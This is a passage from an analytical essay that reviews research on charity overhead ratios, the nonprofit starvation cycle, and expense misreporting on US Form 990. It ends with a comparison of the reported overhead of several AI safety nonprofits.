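With overhead of 15% and a tax rate of 30%, the price is 82 cents. Hung, Lu and Hung found that donations were generally lower where the price was higher, and that the strength of this relationship depended on the type of donor and the year of the data. They report the relationship as a standardised correlation, so a charity could not use it to calculate how much it would lose in donations by hiring a finance manager.

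Combining studies tends to cancel out chance errors, but not errors that many of the studies share. If many of them report the effect of donations on overhead as the effect of overhead on donations, their average will contain the same error.

Better evidence comes from cases where something unrelated to a charity's size changes its costs. Meer's review in IZA World of Labor describes a website where teachers ask for money for classroom projects. The site adds its own costs to each request, which are unrelated to the project's quality. Donors were less likely to give when these costs were higher relative to the amount requested. Reverse causation can hardly explain this, because neither the teacher nor the project's success in attracting donations determined the costs. Together with the experiments, this is good evidence that overhead aversion is real, but not that it is as strong as the accounts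 alone suggest.

### Effective altruists

People in the effective altruism movement ought to care less about overhead than most donors do. The research poster *Overhead As Investment*, by Geiser and Lewis, describes a series of experiments that included some people from the movement and were supported by Effective Altruism Funds.

Geiser and Lewis theorize that donors see all overhead as a loss and forget that fundraising brings in money. In a pilot study with 85 people, they described one charity that saved slightly more lives in the short term and another that spent more on fundraising and would save more lives in the long run. About 66% preferred to give to the first. They then described overhead by the donations it brought in, for instance $1 raised for every $0.30 spent, instead of as a percentage or a cost per donation. In two studies, with 588 and 1,580 participants, people rated charities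 as more efficient when they saw the new description.

The third study recruited online workers and the fourth recruited members of the effective altruism community. In both, participants decided whether a real donation of a fixed sum should pay for a charity's overhead or its programmes, and the new description made them more likely to choose overhead.

This is very weak evidence about how effective altruists feel about overhead. Geiser and Lewis report a single result for the two studies, which had 1,152 participants in total. They don't report how many participants were effective altruists, what share of the effective altruists chose overhead, or whether the new description affected them as much as it affected the online workers. The effective altruists could have been almost indifferent to overhead from the start, or as averse to it as everyone else.

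The new description also works only for fundraising. A payroll system doesn't bring in donations, and neither does a security engineer.

### Who took part

The students in California were about 22 years old on average and were giving away $100 that wasn't their own. Many of the online participants answered hypothetical questions. Qu and Levine Daniel included only donors, but the median participant had given less than $100 in the past year, and about 80% of participants were women. Where researchers observed real donations, the sums were usually small. Of the 855 people who gave after learning that someone had covered the education foundation's overhead, 726 gave $20.

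None of these donors resembles a professional funder, who can go through the budget before making a grant of several hundred thousand dollars.

Some of the research on charities' accounts covers foundations. In the US state of Georgia, for instance, nonprofits with higher fundraising ratios received smaller foundation grants. But a large grant also lowers the recipient's ratio, so it is hard to tell how much the ratio influenced the foundations.

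## Does pressure on overhead damage charities' work?

Donors' dislike of overhead would do little harm if charities ignored it, or if the spending they cut was wasteful anyway. Gregory and Howard (2009), in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, argue that charities give in to it and cut spending they need. In their account the damage builds up over repeated rounds:

1. Funders underestimate what it costs to run a charity.
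2. Charities feel pressure to match those estimates.
3. Charities spend too little on overhead, and report even less than they spend.
4. The low figures confirm funders' expectations, and over time funders expect more work for less money.

Gregory and Howard were consultants at the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits and foundations. They studied four national youth charities, interviewed managers and funders, and drew on earlier research. One network of youth programmes was about to expand when it realised that its data systems couldn't cope. Programme staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand, and one employee spent half of hers typing results into an old database. Another charity had long known that it needed a chief operating officer. When the board finally created the post, the staff were shocked and objected, because they had managed without one for so long.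 By then some of the resistance came from inside the charity, so money alone might not have overcome it.

They cite a survey in which charities most often felt pressure from government agencies (36%), followed by donors (30%) and foundations (24%). They don't report how far these groups overlap, so the share that felt pressure from at least one of them could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. All four youth charities had government contracts, none of which allowed more than 15% for indirect costs.

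### The Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project

The survey was part of the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, a study by the Urban Institute and Indiana University. Its researchers analysed more than 250,000 Forms 990, surveyed 1,500 nonprofits and visited nine. *Nonprofit Overhead Costs* (Bedsworth, Gregory and Howard, 2008), an earlier version of Bridgespan's argument, also relied on the project.

*Getting What We Pay For* (2004), a brief from the project led by Hager, Pollak, Wing and Rooney, draws on the nine visits to compare the three organisations that had the weakest infrastructure with the three that had the strongest.

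| Organisation | Yearly spending | Restricted funding | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy agency | $400,000 | 50% | Inexperienced administrative and fundraising directors, one copy of its accounting software |
| Food bank | $500,000 | 60% | Part-time administrative director, leaking roof |
| Domestic abuse agency | $1 million | 50% | Low salaries, no system for tracking clients |
| Advocacy organisation | $2.2 million | 0% | Two finance staff, a year's expenses in reserve |
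| Health foundation | $5 million | 0% | Three finance staff, recently renovated offices |
| Christian school | $9 million | 0% | Chief operating officer, seven accounting staff |

At the weaker organisations, mismatched second-hand computers kept breaking down. Some had no experienced finance staff and could produce only basic reports, and one with no finance staff had missing invoices and bookkeeping errors. One administrative director told the researchers about doing accounting work without being an accountant. Because pay was low, charities filled important posts with junior people, who often left once they had some experience, or with long-serving employees who had no professional training for the job. Chief executives did some of the missing work themselves, including one who swept out rainwater during the interview.

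The researchers blame a combination of small size and restricted funding. But in these six cases the small organisations are also the ones with restricted funding, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. A seventh organisation spent $40 million a year, got 80% of its money from restricted public sources, and still had inadequate infrastructure, which is some evidence that restrictions matter even for a large charity. None of the tabulated cases is a small charity with unrestricted money, so they can't show whether small size alone is enough to cause the problem.

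The researchers also didn't measure results, but inferred from what they saw and heard that poor infrastructure made these charities less effective. A chief executive's time is almost certainly better spent on work other than sweeping, but nobody knows how many more people the food bank would have fed with a sound roof and a full-time administrator. The pressure on the weakest organisations also came largely from public contracts that paid little towards overhead, not from donors comparing overhead ratios.

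### Two decades of falling ratios

If charities repeatedly go through the starvation cycle, their reported overhead should fall over time. Lecy and Searing (2014), in *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, looked for this decline in an IRS sample of 288,160 returns from 1985 to 2007.

| Share of total expenses | 1985 | 2007 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 19.1% | 15.3% | −3.8 |
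| Fundraising | 1.8% | 3.0% | +1.2 |
| Overhead | 20.9% | 18.3% | −2.6 |

The fall in overhead ratios that Lecy and Searing found amounts to $26,000 a year for a charity with a budget of $1 million. It appeared in every field they examined and remained after they allowed for differences in size and field. The IRS sample overrepresents large charities, so they also compared nonprofits of similar size in 1998 and 2003, using the returns of all charities that filed. Ratios also fell in this comparison among charities with revenue above $100,000.

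Lecy and Searing also found that spending on ordinary staff wages and on professional fees, such as those for accountants and lawyers, fell as a share of expenses, while executives' pay rose. They see this as a reason to worry about the starvation cycle. But they did not separate programme wages from overhead wages, so some of the fall in wages' share may be unrelated to administration.

The fall in reported ratios is well established, but only some of its possible explanations involve underfunded operations. Accounting software and email replaced a lot of clerical work between 1985 and 2007. A charity that needs one bookkeeper instead of two will report lower overhead and a smaller wage bill without losing capacity.

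Lecy and Searing's comparison of similar-sized charities largely rules out growth as the explanation for the fall in overhead ratios. Growth could have lowered some charities' ratios, since the median in the 2003 data rose from 8% for charities with revenue of about $100,000 to 12.6% at about $550,000, then declined as charities got bigger. A lower ratio does not have to mean less money for overhead. A charity that grows from $1 million to $1.5 million while its ratio falls from 20.9% to 18.3% spends about $65,000 more on overhead than before.

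Charities may also have moved costs from the overhead columns to the programme column. Lecy and Searing say their data can't distinguish real cuts from changes in reporting, and they assume both contributed.

The timing also fits the theory poorly. After adjusting for charities' size and field, they estimate that overhead was 1.9 percentage points below its 1985 level in 1993, 3.0 points below in 2003 and 2.5 points below in 2007. About three-quarters of the fall by 2007 came before GuideStar and Charity Navigator existed, and the fall stalled soon after Charity Navigator opened in 2002. If donors' scrutiny of ratios drove the cycle, one would expect the fall to have sped up once anyone could look them up online.

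### What projects cost and what foundations pay

In *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy* (Queenan, Etzel and Prasad, 2016), Bridgespan later tried to measure how far funders underpay by examining the financial records of 20 well-known nonprofits with budgets from $2 million to $650 million. Their indirect costs, excluding fundraising, ranged from 21% to 89% of direct costs, with a median of 40%. Most large foundations paid 15%, so a nonprofit at the median would have to find 18% of a project's full cost elsewhere.

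The rates, which are not overhead ratios, differed by type of organisation, with a median of 25% for charities that provide services directly and 63% for research organisations. A biomedical laboratory had the 89% rate, of which buildings and equipment accounted for 57 points, administration for 24 and knowledge management for 8. An AI safety nonprofit doesn't need a biosafety laboratory, so 63% is a poor guide to its costs.

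All 20 nonprofits had indirect costs above 15%, which is good evidence that the standard rate was too low for organisations like these. But it isn't evidence that they went without overhead they needed. Queenan and colleagues measured what the nonprofits spent, so they must have found the money, and Bridgespan describes them all as high-performing.

Even when a well-run charity can still afford the accountants it needs, a cap on overhead can use up its flexible money and its leaders' time. In 2014, Save the Children USA used between $12 million and $18 million of unrestricted money to cover indirect costs that its funders had not paid. Its chief executive would rather have spent it on work such as developing promising new practices. Foundation staff sometimes help by relabelling indirect costs as direct ones or adding a general support grant. When Bridgespan looked at ten grantees of one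 large foundation, seven had received extra money in these ways. Some chief executives reported spending up to 40% of their time negotiating indirect costs and raising money to fill the gaps. The scientist in charge of one research nonprofit had set aside two hours for science but spent them on these negotiations.

### Does more overhead bring better results?

Altamimi and Liu (2022), in an article also called *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, compared overhead with attendance, their measure of success, at US arts nonprofits from 2008 to 2018. Higher overhead went with higher attendance up to a point, and with lower attendance beyond it.

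An article in The Conversation puts the best level of overhead at 35%, which is the BBB Wise Giving Alliance's limit and above the other watchdogs' thresholds. Attendance fell by 9% at organisations that spent far too little on overhead and by 30% at those that spent far too much. These results give some support to both sides of the argument.

A curve of this shape is also fairly flat near the top, so modest pressure may do little harm. For illustration, suppose that the percentage loss of attendance grows with the square of the distance from the best ratio:

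L = k(O − 35)²

If an organisation with 5% overhead loses 9% of its attendance, k is 0.01, and an organisation with 25% overhead loses only 1%.

The 35% figure probably doesn't apply to other kinds of charity. Altamimi and Liu say they are not proposing a new rule for all nonprofits, since arts organisations have to spend more than most on marketing, and museums more on security. Marketing also sells tickets, so overhead has an unusually direct effect on attendance. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because a museum with a popular collection may be able to afford a larger office.

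In a newer article, *Relying heavily on contractors can cut attendance by 27%*, Altamimi and Liu warn arts nonprofits against replacing too many employees with contractors and temporary workers. This fits the idea that cutting permanent staff can be a false economy, but it isn't a test of overhead, because contractors may do programme work too.

There is little evidence from other fields. Lecy and Searing cite research from 1991, later confirmed, that charities with the lowest administrative costs are more vulnerable to financial shocks, presumably because they have less overhead to cut before they have to cut programmes. But in 2014 Lecy and Searing knew of no solid research linking low overhead to how well charities perform.

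### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

One way to find out whether charities are short of money for overhead is to give them money without conditions and see how they spend it. The American philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given away more than $26 billion since 2019, including $7.2 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), much of it in unrestricted gifts. According to the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Emerging Impacts* (2023), the gifts have often come as a surprise, and recipients may spend them however and whenever they like.

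The Center, a research organisation that advises foundations, studied the recipients for three years. In the first year, 277 responded. Fortune (2022) reported that fears that small groups would be overwhelmed or other donors would withdraw had proved largely unfounded. The final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau et al., 2025), draws on a survey of 813 leaders and a comparison of recipients' tax returns with those of similar nonprofits. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year.

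Many recipients spent on operational capacity. Of those that answered the question, 47% had used or planned to use some of the money to upgrade technology, 46% to train staff or leaders, and 37% to raise salaries. About two-thirds had hired people, typically two, and only ten nonprofits had failed to keep posts they intended to be permanent.

The recipients' finances also looked healthy. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's expenses had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% at similar nonprofits, and recipients had twice as many months of expenses in reserve. Only 7% of leaders expected a lot of difficulty in covering ongoing costs once the money ran out, though another 21% expected some. It is early to judge, since even the nonprofits that received their gifts in 2020 had typically spent only 60% of the money.

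Seven in ten leaders said the gift had significantly strengthened their ability to achieve their mission, or would do so. But $5 million would very likely help a charity in any case, so this result doesn't test the narrower claim behind the starvation cycle, that charities were spending too small a share of their money on overhead.

*How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh, 2025) tests whether funding restrictions hold down charities' overhead. If they do, overhead should take up a larger share of a charity's spending after it receives an unrestricted gift. Walsh matched each of 567 recipients with four nonprofits that had similar finances in the years before the gift, then compared how the two groups changed afterwards.

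Recipients' overhead ratios rose by 0.75 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise was no larger among charities that had depended more on restricted money. Recipients passed on about a quarter of their new spending as grants and divided the rest much as before. Pay rose by 9% for the highest-paid employee and by 5.8% for employees below senior level. Walsh concludes that the starvation cycle had not been constraining these nonprofits.

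This is the best test so far, but it isn't decisive. Walsh's margin of error allows for a true rise of up to 1.9 percentage points, equal to most of the fall that Lecy and Searing found over 22 years. Walsh also treats the starvation cycle as a problem of restricted donations. A gift from Scott is unrestricted, but the recipient still has to appeal to other donors who may dislike overhead, so it still has a reason to keep its reported ratio low. In the Center's survey, 61% of leaders said they had used the gift to show other funders that their organisation was credible.

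A charity can also gain capacity while its overhead ratio stays the same. If its budget grows by a quarter and the ratio doesn't change, it has a quarter more to spend on finance staff and computers. Some charities may have bad computers because they are poor, not because funders object to paying for computers. An unrestricted gift would solve that problem without changing the ratio.

Walsh found no significant change in savings relative to spending, which seems to conflict with the Center's finding on reserves. But the Center compared recipients with other nonprofits after the gift, and recipients may already have had larger reserves before it. Walsh also estimated an increase in liquid savings, but that estimate is very imprecise.

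Both studies share a larger problem. In *Three Year Study on the Impact of MacKenzie Scott’s Large, Unrestricted Gifts*, the Center describes her giving as a “natural experiment”, but she didn't choose recipients at random. Her team looked for stable finances, experienced leaders and evidence of results. Charities like that might have grown faster than their peers without her money. Walsh's matching deals with some of this by comparing charities with similar histories, while the Center matched them on budget, field and sources of income. (The Center has itself received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the study.)

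Selection also makes starvation harder to find, because large, well-managed charities are unlikely to have badly neglected facilities. The median recipient had a budget of $7 million, while most American nonprofits spend $500,000 or less. The weakest organisations in the Overhead Cost Project all spent under $1.2 million.

### Do low figures lower funders' expectations?

The last step of the cycle, in which charities' low figures persuade funders that low overhead is realistic, has the least evidence behind it. Gregory and Howard themselves cite a survey of 820 foundations in which only 20% said that their grants included enough overhead to cover the time grantees spent on reporting. They take this to mean that most funders know their rates are too low. If so, the problem isn't mainly ignorance, and more honest accounts might not change much, because a foundation can know what a project costs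 and still prefer that someone else pay for the overhead.

Donors don't seem to get their beliefs from charities' accounts either. In the 2018 Grey Matter survey, American donors thought a typical charity spent 28% on overhead, more than the 18.3% that charities had reported in 2007. The share they considered reasonable did fall after 2012, as the cycle predicts, but the survey can't show that charities' figures were the reason.

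The overhead rates that foundations allow have not obviously spiraled downward. In 2009 Gregory and Howard put the average allowance at 10% to 15% of each grant, which is about 11% to 18% of direct costs. A later Bridgespan article gives a usual range of 10% to 20% of direct costs. Rates that stay too low for years can still do damage, but through a constant shortfall rather than a cycle of falling rates.

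The strongest evidence shows that donors dislike overhead and that many grants pay less than a project's full cost. The evidence that charities go without things they need as a result is weaker, and comes mostly from site visits and consultants' clients. That claim is most convincing for small charities that depend on restricted public contracts, while Walsh's results are evidence against it for larger charities with good managers.

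## Do charities misreport their costs to look lean?

Charities sort their own expenses into the three columns of Form 990, and the IRS rarely checks the result. Michelle Yetman, an accounting professor who studies these returns, says in *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management* (Byrne, 2024) that the agency has little incentive to audit a form on which no tax is due. A charity can therefore lower its reported overhead ratio by reclassifying expenses, without changing what it spends.

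### Ways to lower the ratio on paper

The crudest way for a charity to look lean is to leave out the cost of fundraising. A telemarketing firm usually keeps its fee and passes on the rest of what it collects. The charity should report everything donors gave as income and the fee as a fundraising expense. If it records only the money it received, a practice called netting, the fee doesn't appear in its accounts.

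*Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) gives the example of a charity that spends $60,000 on programmes, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising. It then hires a telemarketer, who collects $25,000 and keeps $18,750. The charity spends the remaining $6,250 on programmes.

| How the charity reports the $18,750 fee | Overhead | Total expenses | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
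| All as fundraising | $48,750 | $115,000 | 42% |
| Half as fundraising, half as programme spending | $39,375 | $115,000 | 34% |
| Not at all | $30,000 | $96,250 | 31% |

Honest reporting can hurt a charity's rating. According to the magazine CFO (2007), Cancer Fund of America, one of the charities in the FTC's later case, reported its telemarketers' fees correctly. Fundraising came to more than 55% of its $17 million budget in 2005, and Charity Navigator gave it one star out of four.

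Nonprofits have more room for judgement when they allocate staff time. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits*, by Wing, Pollak and colleagues, reports that barely a third of nonprofits in the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project's survey tracked staff time by function in each pay period. Only 25% of those with foundation grants correctly counted the cost of writing the proposals as fundraising. The figure was 17% for government grants, though some of these are really contracts, to which different rules apply. Some nonprofits charged all their accounting fees to programmes.

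A newsletter that explains a disease and also asks for money has what accountants call a joint cost. In limited circumstances, the charity may split that cost between education and fundraising, so if a $100,000 mailing is 60% educational, only $40,000 counts as fundraising. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities Zero Sum Filing Game* recounts how charities fought rules that made them count part of such mailings as fundraising, arguing that the material advanced their mission. They had a point, since a leaflet about stroke symptoms may well save someone's life, but a charity can put a leaflet like that in almost any appeal.

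Putting a higher value on donated goods lowers a charity's overhead ratio. *The Quality of Financial Reporting by Nonprofits*, a 2004 brief from the Overhead Cost Project, describes a food bank with about $500,000 in yearly cash expenses and $2 million in donated food. If its overhead were $100,000, that would be 20% of its cash expenses but 4% of its total expenses, including the food. Valuing the same food at $3 million would lower the ratio to 2.9%.

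Like free computing, donated office space and professional services raise the overhead ratio on Form 990, which leaves them out of expenses, while audited accounts include them. A funder told another organisation in the brief that it would not renew a grant because overhead was over 30%. The ratio was 12% with the donated space and services included.

Some of these choices are lawful, such as a reasonable estimate of how a director divides her time. Netting always breaks the rules, but it is deception only if somebody knows the figure is wrong. Yetman and Yetman (2004), in *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations*, describe a case where there is little doubt that somebody knew. A charity collected over $100 million a year to pass on to other charities. It wrote cheques to them, entered the payments in its books, then voided the cheques and kept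 the money. Its Form 990 showed no administrative or fundraising expenses, and its auditor had never objected to its accounts.

### Donations that cost nothing to raise

Researchers first noticed the problem because so many charities reported spending nothing on fundraising. Animal People's *GAO hits nonprofits for hiding professional fundraising fees* (2002) cites a 1999 Urban Institute study in which 59% of 58,127 charities that received public donations reported no fundraising expenses. Many of them may have been small groups that relied on volunteers.

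That explanation works less well for larger charities. Wing and colleagues found that 37% of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in contributions reported no fundraising costs. So did a quarter of those with $1 million to $5 million, and nearly a fifth of those with more than $5 million. They also found that 13% of nonprofits reported no management expenses. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that Scripps Howard had counted 15,389 US nonprofits with budgets of $1 million or more that reported no fundraising costs, or 41% of all nonprofits of that size. The Scripps Howard count is weaker evidence, because some of these nonprofits are funded by fees and don't ask for donations.

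A charity can also be correct to report zero overhead if a related entity reports it instead. Large nonprofits often consist of several legal entities, each of which normally files its own return. In three of the five largest groups that the Overhead Cost Project visited, one entity reported all or nearly all of the overhead. But a charity that raises its own money will struggle to justify reporting zero fundraising costs. Yetman and Yetman point out that even sending receipts to donors and keeping records of their gifts count as fundraising. In their sample from 1985 to 2000, 46% of nonprofits with at least $100,000 in donations still reported no fundraising expenses.

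The Overhead Cost Project deliberately included two charities that reported zero fundraising expenses among its nine case studies, and both reports were wrong. One charity had a part-time employee who did nothing but fundraising, a director who helped, and a direct mail campaign. The other's audited accounts showed more than $500,000 of fundraising expenses, but a tax specialist at the same audit firm entered zero on Form 990. Almost a year later, nobody at the charity had noticed the error, and nobody could explain it.

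### Checking returns against other records

Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*, looked for the same kind of contradiction on a larger scale. As Yetman explained to Byrne, they searched the websites of nonprofits that reported no fundraising expenses for signs of fundraising. They also obtained audited accounts for some of these nonprofits, which often showed fundraising expenses missing from Form 990. They concluded that at least some of the reported zeros were false.

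Keating and colleagues had a better check, because some states require telemarketers to report how much they collect and how much they pass on. The researchers matched reports from eight states for 1995 to 2004 to Form 990s, which gave them 4,063 yearly returns from 1,382 nonprofits that had certainly paid for fundraising. They counted a return as netted if it showed no fundraising expenses or if its total contributions were smaller than the amount the telemarketers had collected. On the remaining returns, they looked for fundraising expenses smaller than the telemarketers' fees, which would mean that some of the fees were recorded in another column.

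These tests flagged 27% of the returns for netting and another 9% for moving fees out of fundraising. Some of these may be false alarms, because a campaign can straddle two financial years. When the researchers compared one year of telemarketing with three years of returns, the figures dropped to 14% and 4%. But the tests also miss many cases, because a charity with large donations from other sources can net a whole campaign and still report contributions bigger than the telemarketers' total.

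The published version, by Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2008), gives a much higher figure: 74% of filings failed to report telemarketing expenses properly. The most likely reason is a stricter definition. Form 990 had a separate line for professional fundraising fees, and a charity that put the fees on a different line would break the rules without necessarily changing its overhead ratio. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to how often the ratio is wrong, at least among charities that use telemarketers.

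Evidence from outside the United States is less direct. *Reporting Transparency of British Charities* applied Benford's law, by which the first digit of many naturally occurring figures is d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the figures in a charity's accounts should start with 1 and under 5% with 9. By this test, about a quarter of the charities sampled had potentially misreported their accounts between 2007 and 2015. Unusual digits are a reason to look more closely at a charity's accounts, but they don't show that anyone reported overhead as programme spending.

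### Motive

Researchers try to infer the motive for misreporting from which charities do it, because returns don't record why a figure is wrong. Earlier studies had found that nonprofits with higher programme shares received more donations and paid their managers more. Krishnan and colleagues used these relationships to measure how much each nonprofit stood to gain from a better ratio, and found more misreporting among those with more to gain. This fits deliberate misreporting, but it might also happen if charities whose donors care about the ratio do more public fundraising, and so have more fundraising costs to get wrong.

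Krishnan and Yetman (2011), in *Institutional Drivers of Reporting Decisions in Nonprofit Hospitals*, found a similar pattern in hospitals. They found that hospitals under more pressure to look efficient, and those with more income from donations, shifted more costs into the programme category.

Keating and colleagues attribute netting more to a lack of accounting skill than to intent. Charities whose telemarketers kept the largest share had the most to hide, but they were no more likely than others to use netting. Small size was a much better predictor. The median charity that used netting had assets of $255,000, compared with about $3.5 million for the rest. This is good evidence that inexperience matters, but it doesn't rule out intent. Half the campaigns in the matched data passed on 30% or less of what they raised, so most of these charities had an embarrassing cost to hide, and a small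 charity may expect that nobody will check.

Nearly all the errors in the nine case studies made overhead look lower, which the 2004 brief calls no coincidence. But carelessness would tend to have the same effect. A bookkeeper who doesn't split the director's salary between programmes and overhead may well leave it all under programmes, and forgetting a fundraising cost can only reduce the fundraising total.

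Charities also make mistakes that can't be meant to impress donors. Form 990 has a box for reporting thefts and similar losses. Yetman told Byrne that in one of her samples, about 5% of organisations had ticked the box but described something innocent, such as selling a building. Jeffrey Burks of Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business found that nonprofits make accounting errors at almost twice the rate of companies of similar size, most likely because they spend so little on administration. If he is right, low overhead can itself make accounts inaccurate, because a charity that saves money by not employing a competent finance manager is more likely to understate its remaining overhead.

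### Audits, accountants and new rules

Audits appear to make cost reporting more accurate. In the 2006 version of the telemarketing study, an audited charity was 34 percentage points less likely to use netting than a similar unaudited one. Yetman and Yetman (2012), in *The Effects of Governance on the Accuracy of Charitable Expenses*, found more accurate programme ratios at nonprofits with better audits, closer board monitoring, and more oversight from lenders and regulators. In their 2004 paper, they found that nonprofits were more likely to report at least some administrative expenses if they had issued municipal bonds or received government grants, both of which bring outside scrutiny. None of these studies assigned audits or lenders at random, and boards that hire good auditors probably already cared about the accounts.

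The evidence on whether outside accountants reduce misreporting is mixed. Krishnan and colleagues found less misreporting among nonprofits that used one. In the 2006 telemarketing data, 72% of charities that netted their telemarketing costs paid accounting fees, compared with 71% of the others. But the published version found that charities using outside accounting services were more likely to classify telemarketing costs correctly. Wing and colleagues partly blame auditors, who they say did not apply the profession's audit standards to Form 990 or treat the division between programmes and overhead as an important audit issue, even though donors relied on both.

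The two groups of researchers also disagree about SOP 98-2, which changed the rules on joint costs in 1998. Krishnan and colleagues found that the change made misreporting less likely, while Keating and colleagues found no effect on whether charities moved telemarketing fees out of fundraising. Both findings could be right, because only 23% of the nonprofits in the telemarketing study said they used the joint-cost rules.

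### When low figures become the benchmark

One agency in the 2004 brief was planning to change how it divided its expenses because similar agencies reported less overhead. Its peers' figures may have been wrong too, but they would still have threatened its funding. Lecy and Searing compare the process to a price war, in which each charity has to match the lowest reported ratio, whether or not it is accurate. In the starvation cycle, one charity's understated costs can then become the standard for the next applicant.

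How far this goes depends on how much charities copy each other. Suppose every charity has a true ratio O, and each year reports a weighted average of O and a target s percentage points below what its peers reported the year before. If the target has weight w, reported ratios R follow

Rₜ₊₁ = (1 − w)O + w(Rₜ − s)

and settle at

R = O − ws / (1 − w)

Suppose every charity has a true overhead ratio of 25%, but reports a weighted average of that ratio and a target two points below what its peers report. With equal weights, reported ratios fall to 23% and stay there. If the target gets 90% of the weight, they fall to 7%. A charity that still reports 25% then looks extravagant, and may cut spending it needs in order to match its peers' understated figures.

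The most blatant misreporting does not appear to have become more common. In Lecy and Searing's data, 782 of 6,124 nonprofits (13%) reported no overhead in 1985, compared with 809 of 15,334 (5%) in 2007. Keating and colleagues also found that misreporting became less common over the ten years they studied. If misreporting helped lower average overhead ratios over this period, it probably did so through subtler choices, such as how to divide a salary between programs and overhead.

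### Conditions that make distortion likely

An organisation is most likely to understate its overhead when outsiders can see the ratio and base their funding on it, the organisation decides how to divide its own costs, and nobody with access to the underlying records checks the division. The hospital study supports part of this, since cost shifting rose with outside pressure and fell with regulatory oversight.

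Caps on indirect costs also give grantees a reason to bill shared costs directly to projects. Weak bookkeeping can make the overhead ratio wrong even where funders ignore it, so an implausibly low figure isn't by itself evidence that anyone was trying to please a donor.

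## What do the accounts of AI safety nonprofits show?

AI safety nonprofits in the United States file the same Form 990 as other charities, so anyone can work out their overhead ratios. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, does research and public outreach on the dangers of superintelligent AI. According to its Form 990, MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024, 23% of it on management and fundraising.

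Readers can compare MIRI with other AI safety nonprofits on websites that republish tax returns, such as Siviq. MATS Research trains new researchers through mentored projects, while Redwood Research and Palisade Research do technical research. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the online forum LessWrong and an event venue, and BERI provides free services to university research groups. For METR, ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* gives the total, and GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* gives a rounded programme share.

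| Organisation | Total | Programme | Management and general | Fundraising | Overhead ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Research | $2,926,442 | $2,215,834 | $710,608 | $0 | 24.3% | Siviq |
| MIRI | $6,508,701 | $5,007,867 | $1,478,404 | $22,430 | 23.1% | MIRI |
| METR | $8,234,524 | about $6.9 million | about $1.3 million, including any fundraising | – | about 16% | ProPublica, GiveRadar |
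| Lightcone Infrastructure | $818,217 | $714,105 | $100,587 | $3,525 | 12.7% | Siviq |
| Palisade Research | $1,508,831 | $1,327,260 | $152,810 | $28,761 | 12.0% | Siviq |
| Redwood Research | $2,922,498 | $2,647,359 | $275,139 | $0 | 9.4% | Siviq |
| BERI | $7,565,461 | $7,148,128 | $413,157 | $4,176 | 5.5% | Siviq |

All seven are within CharityWatch's 25% limit for a "highly efficient" charity, though MATS only barely. MATS, MIRI and probably METR would have exceeded Charity Navigator's old 15% limit. The METR figure is the least reliable, since GiveRadar's page also gives the average programme share of METR's peers as 0%, apparently because it has no figures for them.

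These seven are fairly well-known American organisations that file full returns, so they are not a representative sample. The sample leaves out university groups, foreign organisations and projects that belong to a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that provides a project's legal status and administration, usually for a percentage fee. A sponsored project's costs appear in the sponsor's accounts. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* explains that FAR.AI was a sponsored project for most of 2022, before it became a separate charity and began to publish its own returns. Very small charities can file a shorter form, or just an electronic postcard if their revenue is under $50,000. The organisations most likely to have weak operations are therefore the hardest to find in the data.

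### Fundraising costs of zero

MATS and Redwood both reported no fundraising expenses, even though MATS received $6.3 million in contributions in 2024. BERI's $4,176 consists entirely of staff pay and comes to 0.3% of its payroll, or about six hours a year for each full-time employee. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* show $45.2 million in contributions and have no line for fundraising at all. (The institute campaigns on the risks of AI and funds other organisations.)

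These figures alone are not evidence of misreporting, although many of the zero fundraising costs that researchers have checked at other charities turned out to be wrong. An organisation with a few institutional funders has no mailings or telemarketers to pay for. Some of its proposal costs may also belong under programmes, because a funder commissioned the research. MATS also received $1.5 million from BERI, which was running part of the MATS programme that year.

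Still, someone usually has to write funding proposals. If MATS's two directors had spent a tenth of their time on fundraising, their pay for that time would have been about $24,000. Reclassifying that amount from management to fundraising would leave the overhead ratio at 24.3%, but reclassifying it from programmes to fundraising would raise the ratio to 25.1%, just over CharityWatch's limit.

Low fundraising spending may also just mean that an organisation isn't raising much money. MIRI spent $22,430 on fundraising in 2024 and received $596,000 in contributions, which looks very efficient even though MIRI spent almost $5 million more than it took in that year. It ended the year with $15.2 million in net assets.

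### Researchers on the executive pay line

Form 990 has a line for the pay of officers, directors and key employees, which is not the same as the cost of management. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* labels it "executive compensation" and shows it rising from 19% of MIRI's expenses in 2023 to 48% in 2024. A donor might conclude from this that MIRI's managers had given themselves a large raise.

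But other salaries fell from $2.8 million to $1.2 million over the same period, and the two lines together grew by only 4%. This is most likely because MIRI began reporting some of its researchers' pay on the executive line. Its 2024 return lists several researchers and other employees alongside the officers, and assigns 86% of the pay on that line to programmes.

ProPublica lists twelve people under "Key Employees and Officers" at METR, and six of them, including the highest paid, are technical staff. This is partly because charities must name their best-paid employees as well as their officers on Form 990, and in this field the best-paid employee is often a researcher or an engineer. Siviq ranks BERI above 80% of similar nonprofits for "top officer pay", but that officer is a senior policy analyst.

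None of this affects the overhead ratio if the organisation divides each person's pay correctly among the three columns, but it means that high "executive" pay at a research organisation is not a sign of a large administration.

### Computing, security and research management

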